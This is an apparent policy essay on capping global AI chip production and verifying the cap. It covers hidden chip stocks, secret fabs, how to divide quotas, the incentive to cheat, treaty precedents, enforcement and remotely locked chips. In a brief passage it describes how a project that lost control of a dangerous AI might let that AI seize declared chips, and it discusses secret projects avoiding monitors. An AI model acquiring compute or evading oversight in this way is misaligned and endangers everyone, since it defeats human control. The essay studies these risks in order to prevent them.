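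The hidden old chips fall from 1.5 per cent of the total to 0.0015 per cent, but they can still do as much computing as before. If someone diverts 1 per cent of new production, the diverted chips amount to twice the hidden old stock in the first year. Over five years they amount to more than a billion H100-equivalents, almost 700 times that stock.

If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model stays fixed, the share of chips that inspectors can tolerate losing has to fall fourfold every year. By the fifth year, they could tolerate losing only about one H100-equivalent in 26,000. The share would have to fall faster if better methods let developers build such a model with fewer chips.

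If the stock instead grew only 1.25-fold a year, factories would make about 205 million H100-equivalents over the five years, and a constant 1 per cent diversion rate would remove about 2 million of them. The hidden old chips would still make up 0.5 per cent of the total at the end. The initial search for old chips would therefore matter about as much as factory inspections, whereas with fast growth nearly all the risk comes from new production.

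A reporting threshold set as a percentage of the world's computing capacity would exempt larger and larger stocks of chips as capacity grows. Plan A's search in the first year covers companies with more than 0.001 per cent of that capacity. If governments kept this threshold permanently, then after five years of fourfold growth a company could own almost 2.9 million H100-equivalents without having to register. A threshold set at a fixed number of H100-equivalents would avoid this, but officials would have to register many more owners every year.

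Whether the hidden share or the hidden quantity matters more depends on the danger. A government that wanted to overpower its rivals would gain little from 0.0015 per cent of the world's chips. But a project that lost control of a dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe regardless of how many chips everyone else had.

A large declared stock might even help such an AI if the secret project could take over some of the declared chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post fears it could take a few per cent, and one per cent would be about a billion H100-equivalents in the fifth year of the example. Plan A's data centres are designed to prevent this, but the possibility makes a falling share weak evidence of safety.

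Old chips also wear out. If they last about five years, as the same commenter believes, a secret project that relied on them would have few left by the mid-2030s and would need new chips, either diverted or made in its own factory.

### Could a state hide a factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a factory for the most advanced AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. The concentration of the industry supports their view. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Governments have spent heavily on competing with it openly, with limited success.

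A wafer with 60 H100 processors and a 70 per cent yield provides 42 working ones, so making 1.5 million in a year would take roughly 36,000 wafers, or 3,000 a month. A secret fab would probably have older equipment. If its processors had 0.4 times the H100's performance and only 40 per cent of them worked, it would need about 13,000 wafers a month to provide the same total performance, nearly a tenth of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. It would also need its own clean rooms, a large and steady supply of electricity and very pure water, and thousands of skilled workers whose former employers would notice they had left.

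A secret fab's machines would be even harder to explain. Buyers of ASML's most advanced lithography machines depend on the company for spare parts and repairs. If ASML reported where each machine was and sent engineers only to declared sites, a secret fab would struggle to use one. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, particularly if smaller and simpler fabs could eventually make enough chips to violate the agreement. They think that even then, a secret fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

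China is the main complication because it already makes AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines, using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines instead. IFP argues that Chinese production still depends on importing these older machines and high-bandwidth memory, and that the United States could stop that production from expanding by blocking both. This dependence is useful to inspectors because foreign suppliers have records of what they sold.

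Those records are less complete than they could be. The House committee found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions, and that weak checks after a sale let Chinese fabs keep restricted machines running. A consortium would therefore start without a reliable list of what each Chinese fab could produce.

For this reason, a secret production line inside a known factory is more plausible than a secret factory. A fab that officially made phone or car chips would already have the buildings, electricity and staff, and satellite images could not show which chips it was making. Inspectors would need access to every fab with suitable machines, including those whose owners declared no AI chips, and would have to compare the masks and wafers there with what the owners reported. Tracking the memory supply would provide a second check, as long as China made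 little memory of its own.

China is working to remove that check. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that American sales of the H200 help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's effort to build a complete domestic supply chain. If China also learns to make lithography machines, foreign sales records will no longer show how many it has. Blocking tool exports would slow China's chip production now, but it would also give Chinese toolmakers more customers. If an agreement were signed in 2029, outsiders might understand China's chip industry less well by then than they do today.

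Chips might also stop needing advanced fabs. A reader of the AI Futures Project's research post predicts that analog processors, which use physical effects to calculate, will start to gain ground between 2030 and 2035 and could be at least a million times as efficient as today's chips. This prediction extrapolates from laboratory examples, and few laboratory devices reach mass production on schedule. If it came true, a consortium that monitored today's chip factories would miss the factories making analog processors.

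### How far a hidden project might get

Plan A estimates that a competent secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading AI companies had before the deal. In one branch of its scenario, China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which at that ratio implies that a leading company would have had about 15 million. Plan A gives such a project about a 10 per cent chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

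Hamamoto explains that in the scenario, expert-level AI equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field. Companies reach this level openly in 2035 and then stop. For several years, customers worldwide could therefore legally use AI as capable as anything the secret project was trying to build. But nobody would be monitoring the project's AI or limiting what it worked on, so the project could use it to develop better AI and continue towards superintelligence while everyone else waited.

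The 10 per cent estimate assumes, among other things, that China would begin diverting chips only a year before the deal. A government that started earlier could divert more, especially if years of public debate gave it warning. The estimate also assumes that the United States would enforce the agreement competently. American export enforcement has been underfunded in recent years, according to CNAS, so it would have to improve considerably.

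The danger from hidden chips also depends on when the deal begins. In a reply under *Additional Research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan says the odds look very good if the deal begins a year before AI can automate coding, and better if it begins earlier. Secret projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until AI was already speeding up its own development, because the chips they had hidden would then run far more capable software.

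Progress in methods could make up for the secret project's shortage of chips. If methods improved threefold a year and the project could use all of the improvements, it would take about three years to reach the effective compute that a leading company had before the deal. If the consortium held the improvement to 1.6-fold a year, the project would need about seven years. It would still have to get from there to expert-level AI. The 10 per cent estimate therefore depends as much on Plan A's limits on algorithms as on its search for chips.

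The authors also assume that the project could not secretly use the legal expert-level AI systems for its research, because monitors would notice. This may be the hardest assumption to enforce, since those systems would be helping millions of people with ordinary software and science, and many of the questions useful to a secret AI project would look just like theirs.

A commenter under the same post worries that if one H100 can do as much computing as a human brain, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents has plenty of hardware and lacks only the right method.

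Finally, the project has to stay secret for years. If it took ten years and investigators had a one-in-five chance of finding it each year, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout. If their yearly chance were only 5 per cent, it would have about a 60 per cent chance. Nobody knows which yearly figure is closer to the truth. Some secret weapons programmes were discovered early and others stayed hidden for a long time, but the record leaves out any that were never discovered.

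The 10 per cent applies to a single project. If the United States and China each ran one and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 19 per cent.

The scenario puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10 per cent and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. One reader of the AI Futures Project's research post objects that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. The reader argues that China would benefit from signing even if its secret project achieved nothing, and so thinks cheating is much more likely than the plan suggests.

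The problem with this objection is that China would get the same slowdown by signing and complying, without risking penalties if others discovered the project. A better reason to cheat is insurance against the agreement's collapse. The plan's co-authors think the agreement has about an even chance of failing or seriously weakening within ten years. A government that expected this might want a secret team with experience of forbidden methods, ready for when the race resumed. Such a team could be useful long before it reached expert-level AI, and would need far fewer than 1.5 million chips.

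## Sharing the quota and keeping members inside

A government has less reason to hide chips if it considers its legal share fair and expects other members to stay within theirs. Both judgments depend on how the consortium sets and divides the yearly limit, and the published proposals leave most of this open.

### Who sets the limit

Plan A has no voting procedure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, quotes the closest substitute, under which countries ban a training practice everywhere once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators would allow it, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts it too.

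The critic argues that countries sign agreements to narrow what they have to bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is meant to do. The critic also doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If only those two vote, every disagreement is a tie. If others vote too, a third country may cast the deciding vote, which neither power is likely to accept. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but still considers the loose arrangement a significant improvement on having none.

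Members would find it easier to vote on a production cap than on a training method, because they only have to agree on a number. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto, so the default limit when members can't agree could matter more than any other voting rule. If the published schedule applies unless members change it, a country that wants fast growth only has to block changes. If last year's limit applies until members approve a higher one, a country that wants a freeze can impose it by voting no. Under a schedule that quadruples the limit each year, the limits under these two rules would differ by a factor of four after one failed vote and 16 after two.

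Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing countries and other countries. No member has a veto, and the decision binds those who voted against it, though in practice members have decided by consensus. A chip consortium could require separate majorities of chip-making and chip-buying states, but the two largest powers would have to accept that others could outvote them.

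Emergencies need a faster procedure. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed agreement, a technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs and clusters if waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the council objected. A consortium could give its inspectors a similar power over production, for example after discovering a large diversion. A 30-day halt would hold back about 8 per cent of a year's chips.

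### Dividing the chips

The table divides a yearly limit of 10 million H100-equivalents in four ways. The shares based on existing stock come from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which puts the United States at about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 and the European Union at 5.

| Basis for the shares | United States | China | Everyone else |
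|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | 7.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Population | 0.4 million | 1.7 million | 7.9 million |
| Location of advanced factories | under 1 million | under 1 million | about 9 million |
| Plan A's division of the stock in 2040 | 3.5 million | 2.0 million | 4.5 million |

Shares based on existing stock would disturb current owners least, but they would make the American lead permanent, and governments would argue over the baseline year. Mid-sized economies would also object, because this rule would leave them only a few per cent of new chips. The *Blueprint* argues that they should develop leading AI models together to protect their sovereignty, which would be very difficult with so few chips.

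Dividing the quota by population would give India about 1.8 million chips, more than China and over four times as many as the United States. Many poorer countries lack the data centres and electricity to use their share, so they would want to sell it.

If the consortium instead rewarded countries for their factories, nearly everything would go to Taiwan, since TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips by the UN's estimate. Other countries would then have a reason to build fabs, which a cap should discourage. The result also depends on which stage the consortium counts, since South Korea would do best on memory and the United States on chip design.

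An auction would give the chips to the highest bidders. American companies would probably win most of them, because they already spend far more on AI than anyone else, although the Chinese government could bid too. The advantage of an auction is that it raises money, which the consortium could distribute by population so that a country with few chips would at least get an income from the limit.

Davidson reports in Forethought that under Plan A the United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent and other countries' from 12 to 45 per cent. This would reduce the American lead over China in the main stock from tenfold to 1.75-fold. Each country would also keep a reserve in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, with the reserves divided in the old proportions.

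Rapid growth makes this redistribution much easier. If the US share falls from 80 to 35 per cent while the world's total stock grows 10,000-fold, American compute still rises about 4,400-fold. For the US to reach that share without giving up any chips, the world's stock has to grow at least 2.3-fold (80 ÷ 35). At fivefold growth a year, that takes about six months. At 1.25-fold growth, it takes almost four years, during which American buyers would get no new chips.

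### Too much for China, or too little

Davidson objects that Plan A strengthens China. China's compute would nearly catch up with America's, and publishing all algorithms would close the gap in methods. If the deal collapsed into a race, China would be much more likely to win than it is today, particularly because its manufacturing industry is stronger. Even if the two sides had destroyed each other's data centres and fallen back on their reserves, China would keep the methods and probably the chip technology it had gained. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a single global dictator. He calls the objection far from decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship, but he would like a version that preserves more of the present balance between the two countries.

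China might refuse to sign a deal that preserved the present balance. Friedman thinks Beijing would see a lasting American advantage as containment enforced by technology. Zvi relays a similar view from the commentator Yishan, who expects China to accept equality in AI but not a treaty that makes American superiority permanent. If that is right, Zvi says, probably no deal would be acceptable to both governments, at least without large concessions on other matters. He adds that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure to make them became strong enough.

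China might also think it doesn't need a deal. The critic who pointed out the missing voting procedure puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The Plan A author replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to sign, so if China caught up, the United States would become keener to sign.

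It is unclear how large a lead would make the United States comfortable slowing down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first were asked how big it should be, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that the demand comes from anxiety about China more than from test results, which have consistently shown Chinese models behind. If so, offering Washington a larger share of the chips might not be enough to win its support.

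One compromise would be to divide new chips equally and leave the old ones where they are. In Plan A, the United States starts with 80 per cent of the stock and China with 8 per cent. If each received 40 per cent of new production and the stock grew fourfold a year, the United States would have only 12 per cent more compute than China after two years. If the stock grew 1.25-fold a year, the United States would have 80 per cent more after five years and 21 per cent more after ten. China would have formal equality from the first day, and the growth schedule would determine how long the American lead lasted.

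### Trading quotas

Few countries can make advanced AI chips, so for most countries a quota would have to consist of permits to buy them. Letting members trade these permits would move chips to where people could use them. Under the population rule, American buyers would need another 7.1 million permits to get the 7.5 million chips that the stock rule would give them. At $10,000 a permit, roughly the price of one H100-equivalent, that would cost $71 billion a year, much of which would go to developing countries.

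The Montreal Protocol already lets a member transfer part of its production allowance to another, provided their combined output stays within their combined limit. But AI chips, unlike refrigerant gases, might affect the balance of power. A rich country could buy enough permits to dominate the others, so the consortium would need a ceiling on each member's holdings as well as on the total. Members could also rent out computing time instead of selling permits, which would keep the chips on their own soil and let them end the arrangement later.

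### A small game

A game with two members, A and B, shows the temptation to exceed a quota. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell lists A's yearly benefit first.

| | B keeps to its quota | B exceeds its quota |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its quota | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A exceeds its quota | 12, 4 | 5, 5 |

If B complies, A gets 12 by cheating instead of 10. If B cheats, A gets 5 by cheating instead of 4. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and end up with 5 each, half of what each would get if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

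Inspection and punishment can change the result. A member gains 2 by cheating on a compliant partner, so the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 2. The penalty therefore has to exceed 4 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 20 if they catch one in ten, which is twice what a member gets from the agreement in a year.

Whether a government gains from cheating also depends on how much it values future years. Suppose the agreement collapses once anyone discovers a violation, and both members get 5 a year from then on. A government that values each year at 80 per cent of the one before gains from cheating only if it can hide the violation for at least six years. A government that expects to lose office, or expects the agreement to fail anyway, might value each year at half the one before. It would gain if it could hide the violation for two years.

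If leaders believe that exceeding the quota could itself cause a catastrophe, cheating while the other member complies might be worth 8 to them instead of 12. Each member then prefers to comply as long as the other does. But a member that expects the other to cheat still does better by cheating too, so the danger is mistrust. Inspections help by reassuring members as well as by catching violators. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader considers a harder case, in which both governments could run superintelligence in secret. The deal would then hold only if each government refused to run it even knowing that the other might, which requires a much stronger belief in the danger.

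### What scarcity does to the temptation

A limit that restricts production makes chips more expensive, and the higher price goes to cheats as well as honest sellers. The increase depends on how buyers respond, which economists measure by elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1 per cent. If elasticity stays constant:

price with the cap ÷ price without it = (production without the cap ÷ production with it)^(1/elasticity)

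The next table shows how many times higher the price would be each year with a cap than without one, assuming that uncapped production would grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in the cap | After 3 years, elasticity 1 | After 5 years, elasticity 1 | After 5 years, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.5x | 4.6 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 1.25x | 8.0 | 32 | 5.7 |

If the cap grows 1.5-fold and the elasticity is 1, a chip that would have cost $10,000 in the third year sells for about $46,000. A smuggled cargo of 10,000 chips is then worth about $460 million instead of $100 million. Nobody knows the real elasticity over such a range. The starting point may also be too low, since CNAS (2026) reports that AI companies say they already want more computing than the supply chain can deliver.

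If the limit lets production grow fourfold a year and doesn't restrict anyone, members earn no extra profit by cheating. They also gain less time than they would under a slower schedule. Exceeding its quota by 10 per cent puts a member about 25 days ahead if quotas grow fourfold a year, but more than five months ahead if they grow 1.25-fold. A member that loses its place in the fourfold schedule also gives up a quota next year that would have been four times this year's.

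A schedule that slows down removes these advantages all at once. Under Plan A's path, this would happen around 2034. Prices would begin to rise just as many factories fell idle, so making extra chips would become more profitable and easier. A consortium planning such a slowdown should strengthen its inspections beforehand.

### Ozone, oil and battleships

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful agreement to limit quantities. The original treaty froze the use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases, at 1986 levels from 1989. It then required cuts of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Members later tightened the schedule, and developed countries ended nearly all CFC production and imports by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund that started in 1991 has given them more than $4 billion to convert factories and replace equipment. A year after the treaty took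 effect, members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, once the fund was in place.

Even this agreement had a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and a later study traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Air samples revealed the secret production even though no inspector had found the factories, but undeclared chips would leave no such trace. Demand for CFCs also fell as companies developed substitutes, whereas computing has no substitute and demand for it is growing.

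OPEC, the oil exporters' group, shows what happens when a limit raises prices and nobody punishes cheating. It introduced quotas in 1982, and the political scientist Jeff Colgan later found that its members together exceeded their targets 96 per cent of the time up to 2009, by about 10 per cent on average. Saudi Arabia cut its own production from around 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 3 million in mid-1985 to support the price while others overproduced. It then gave up and raised output, and the oil price fell by more than half in 1986.

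OPEC's rules for dividing the total caused trouble too. While members argued over whether to base quotas on oil reserves, Kuwait raised its stated reserves by about 40 per cent, and several others followed with larger increases. Many analysts suspect they did so to win bigger quotas. A chip consortium that based shares on factory capacity would invite the same behaviour. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota, and lost little by leaving because it could still sell oil to everyone. A country that left a chip consortium, by contrast, should expect to lose its suppliers.

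The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Britain each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American total but settled for 60, partly because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and the US negotiators knew Japan would give way.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the powers soon competed to build more of them, until a further treaty in 1930. Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed more than 11,000 tons, and nobody had the right to weigh them. Chipmakers could similarly get around a cap by making gaming cards that it doesn't cover, or chips whose official rating understates their performance.

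The treaty ended because of its ratios. By the 1930s Japan's naval leaders considered 60 per cent humiliating and demanded equality. When the other powers refused, Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. This supports Yishan's view of what China would accept. A rising power may accept second place while it is weak but will want to renegotiate later, so a chip agreement that lets the ratio change gradually would be more likely to last.

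### Suppliers and holdouts

Like the United States and China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could each make a cap unworkable by refusing to take part. Japan is less prominent than the other three, but its companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers and nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for the most advanced lithography. Asia Times says Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the AI supply chain.

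The United States has already brought these states together in Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 with Japan and South Korea among its signatories, while the Netherlands took part without signing and Taiwan contributed as a guest, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pax Silica*. By June 2026 the Netherlands had joined, but Taiwan was still not listed as a member in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration non-binding and finds no new semiconductor policy in it. If these governments received votes in a chip consortium, China would probably count them as American votes.

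The suppliers would need different incentives. TSMC and the memory makers might do well under a cap. If the cap halved output and doubled prices, their revenue would stay the same while their costs fell, as long as the consortium let them keep the higher price. ASML and Japan's toolmakers would lose orders. An auction of 10 million permits at $10,000 each would raise $100 billion, more than enough to compensate ASML, whose sales were about €33 billion in 2025.

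Taiwan is a harder case because many Taiwanese think the world's dependence on their chips helps protect them from a Chinese attack. They would want security assurances before letting a consortium that included China control their main industry. Taiwan's legal status is less of an obstacle because it already belongs to the World Trade Organization alongside China, as a separate customs territory.

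Countries outside the supply chain have much less power to resist. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering them access to the coalition's computing for beneficial uses, along with technical help and lower costs for poorer members. Those that stayed out would get no chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it pursued superintelligence.

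Such threats work only if the main suppliers have joined. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A chip agreement could similarly require ratification by every state with an advanced fab, a major memory maker or a lithography company before it takes effect. No supplier would then bear the costs alone, but any one of these states could delay the agreement to get better terms.

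### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about limiting chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had held a first dialogue by 24 September. Days later they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

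Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week against new American chip restrictions. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

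The most specific result came out a day after the meeting, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

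Trump has ruled out anything like a consortium. In his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed all global regulation of AI and anything that might control or hold it back, and said the United States would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

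At home, the White House is relying on promises from companies. Six of them, including Nvidia, have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These commitments concern how AI models behave and do not cover chip production.

No government appears to have publicly proposed a cap on chip production. The proposals come from research groups and individual writers, and current US and Chinese policies conflict with a cap. Washington wants to keep China short of advanced chips while American companies buy as many as they can. China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, which Bessent attributes to its efforts to build its own chip industry.

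## Responding to a violation

Suppose one of the largest members of a consortium is allowed to make 10 million H100-equivalents this year. Its companies report making that number, but inspectors at the memory factories find that the factories shipped enough memory stacks for 10.5 million. The 5 per cent discrepancy could come from a bookkeeping mistake, a fab that produced more than planned, or half a million H100-equivalents being diverted to a secret data centre. The consortium has to find out which it is and then decide how to respond.

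### From anomaly to penalty

| Step | What happens | Main causes of delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Monthly counts of wafers, dies and memory disagree | Unfinished chips, late or faulty records | 30 days |
| Inspection | Inspectors count stored parts and question staff | Disputes over access and trade secrets | 24 days |
| Finding | Technical staff decide what happened and who knew | Laboratory tests, the member's right to reply | 30 days |
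| Decision | Governments choose a response | Vetoes, alliances, bargaining over other matters | 30 days |
| Penalty | Members carry it out | Stockpiled parts, objections from suppliers | Hours to years |

The times are illustrative, except for the 24 days, which is the longest the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran delay access to a suspected site. The first four steps take 114 days. If the missing chips ran the whole time, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, 2,000 times the 10²⁴ ceiling that some proposals set for one training run.

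The Iranian case itself took much longer. An opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors visited it within months. The IAEA's board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because European governments were trying to negotiate a solution. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006.

Governments may also hesitate to ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one in another member's territory with as little as 12 hours' notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. An accusation can expose the accuser's intelligence sources, and a mistaken one is embarrassing. A chip agreement could avoid some of these problems by keeping inspectors in the plants permanently.

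Deciding whether a violation has occurred is likely to be the slowest step. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* stresses that the deal creates no global central planner. This also means nobody could issue a finding that binds both Washington and Beijing, so each would judge the other's compliance. Another critic observes that in most of the plan's failure scenarios, the monitoring works and officials explain the warnings away.

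One remedy is to make the penalty automatic unless members vote to stop it. The Iran deal had such a rule, known as snapback. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned 30 days later because the Security Council had not voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they called it invalid, and even an automatic penalty needs governments willing to apply it.

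### Error or breach

An overrun of 5 per cent can be innocent. If a fab expects 70 per cent of its dies to work and 73.5 per cent do, it makes 5 per cent more chips from the same wafers. An honest company would report the improvement and be able to show where the extra chips are.

Inspectors can detect smaller discrepancies more easily by combining counts over many months. Suppose each monthly count has a typical random error of 1 per cent. Over a year these errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3 per cent of the year's output. A steady overrun of 5 per cent would stand out in the first month. A company that secretly diverted 0.5 per cent of its output every month would be much harder to catch, because inspectors would need about three years of counts before the total diverted was three times the typical error.

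A badly calibrated machine or a wrong assumption about spoiled parts can push every count in the same direction, just as theft would. Inspectors would therefore look for signs of concealment, such as altered identity numbers, unexplained night shifts or supposedly failed dies that turn out to be scrap silicon. Employees could tell them who had ordered what. A consortium could also treat members more leniently if they reported a discrepancy before inspectors found it, which would give companies a reason to check their own books.

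### Penalties in order of severity

| Response | How soon it works | Against a member with its own complete supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller quota | Next year | Only if the member accepts it |
| No new machines or spare parts | Months to years | Little effect |
| No memory | When stockpiles run out | No effect |
| Wider sanctions | Months to years | Costly, but factories keep running |
| Shutdown of chips | Hours to weeks | Works on chips with a lock the owner can't remove |
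| Destruction of data centres and fabs | Hours to days | Works if they are within reach |

The consortium could deduct the excess, plus a surcharge, from the member's next quota. If inspectors catch half of all overruns, the deduction has to be at least twice the excess to deter cheating. At twice the excess, a member that exceeded a quota of 10 million H100-equivalents by 500,000 would lose a million. That would be 10 per cent of next year's quota if quotas stayed flat, but only 2.5 per cent if they quadrupled.

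Under a similar rule in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the following period. Canada was far above its limit and announced in December 2011 that it was withdrawing, so it never made up its excess. A quota penalty therefore works only on members that want to stay in the agreement.

**Machines, parts and memory.** Refusing to sell new lithography machines stops a violator from expanding, but its existing machines keep running until they need parts. Withholding service cuts production sooner. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Cutting off memory works faster still if the violator has to import it, since a packaging plant with a three-month supply of memory stacks can complete chips for only three months.

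Cutting off supplies would not stop a country that made everything it needed itself. When new American rules came into force in October 2022, US toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, but YMTC stayed in production. China still depends on imports for AI chips, but it is working hard to end that dependence. Threats to cut off supplies would therefore be most useful in an agreement's early years.

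The United States would be hard to cut off for a different reason. ASML is Dutch, but it makes the light source for its best machines in California, so the Netherlands could not easily enforce an embargo against the United States. China could retaliate against any embargo by restricting its own exports. In 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many kinds of equipment.

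Trade and financial sanctions affect a violator's economy beyond its chip industry, but they work slowly against a large country. Russia's economy shrank only slightly in 2022, under some of the broadest sanctions ever imposed on a major economy, and grew again in 2023.

**Sabotage.** States might also secretly damage a rival's AI project, for example by corrupting its training runs. Supporters of the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction argue that governments will do this anyway, and that the threat could discourage any country from trying to dominate AI. States could act without a vote, but sabotaging AI projects would do little about a factory that made too many chips.

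### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could be designed to stop unless it regularly received a coded message from somebody other than its owner. One version would work like this:

1. The chip creates a random number and sends it to the issuer of permissions, together with its identity number.
2. If the owner is in good standing, the issuer returns both numbers with an allowance, such as the operations the chip can perform in a day, and adds a digital signature.
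3. The chip checks the signature using a key that its maker built in.
4. The chip counts its operations and stops when it has used up the allowance.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old permission, and counting operations stops them from gaining time by tampering with the clock. A billion chips requesting permission once a day would generate about 11,600 requests a second, which is manageable, especially if data centres batch their requests.

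How long each permission lasts determines how quickly a shutdown takes effect. With weekly permissions, a violator could keep computing for up to seven days. Hourly permissions would reduce that to up to an hour, but a network failure could then halt hospitals and banks that relied on AI.

Most of the components of a lock for AI chips already exist. Many processors start only software signed by their maker. A remote user can verify which H100 they are using and which software it has loaded, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers can switch on later by buying a licence. But no existing AI chip has a lock that can withstand attack by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

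*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) estimated that weaker versions of such mechanisms could be ready in months and good ones in two to five years. The longer estimate assumes a state that might tamper in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. More than a year later, a group that had drafted a proposed treaty knew of no significant progress. The group hoped that governments could adapt existing chips in one to two years if those governments already knew where the chips were.

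These estimates are probably too optimistic for a chip that must shut down after an agreement has collapsed. By then, the owner's engineers would have had years to study the lock, and they could attack it openly because the owner would no longer fear being caught.

How long the locks take to develop matters a lot if the stock of chips is growing quickly. On Plan A's path, the stock is 25 times its original size at the end of 2031 and 631 times at the end of 2033. If locks took two years to develop from the start of 2030, unlocked chips would make up 4 per cent of the stock by the end of 2033. If they took four years, unlocked chips would still make up 63 per cent of the stock a year after the locks were ready. A consortium could avoid this by delaying fast growth until the locks were ready.

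The permissions could also allow a milder response than a complete shutdown. Equipment could let a violator's data centres run finished models but not train new ones, so its hospitals and businesses could keep using AI. *Plan A*, a follow-up post suggesting further work on the scenario, says some work on fitting such equipment to existing sites is in progress but more is needed.

Getting governments to accept kill switches may be as difficult as engineering them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could use them. Under this kind of agreement, the US and Chinese governments would each have to accept kill switches controlled by their main rival.

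### Mutually assured compute destruction

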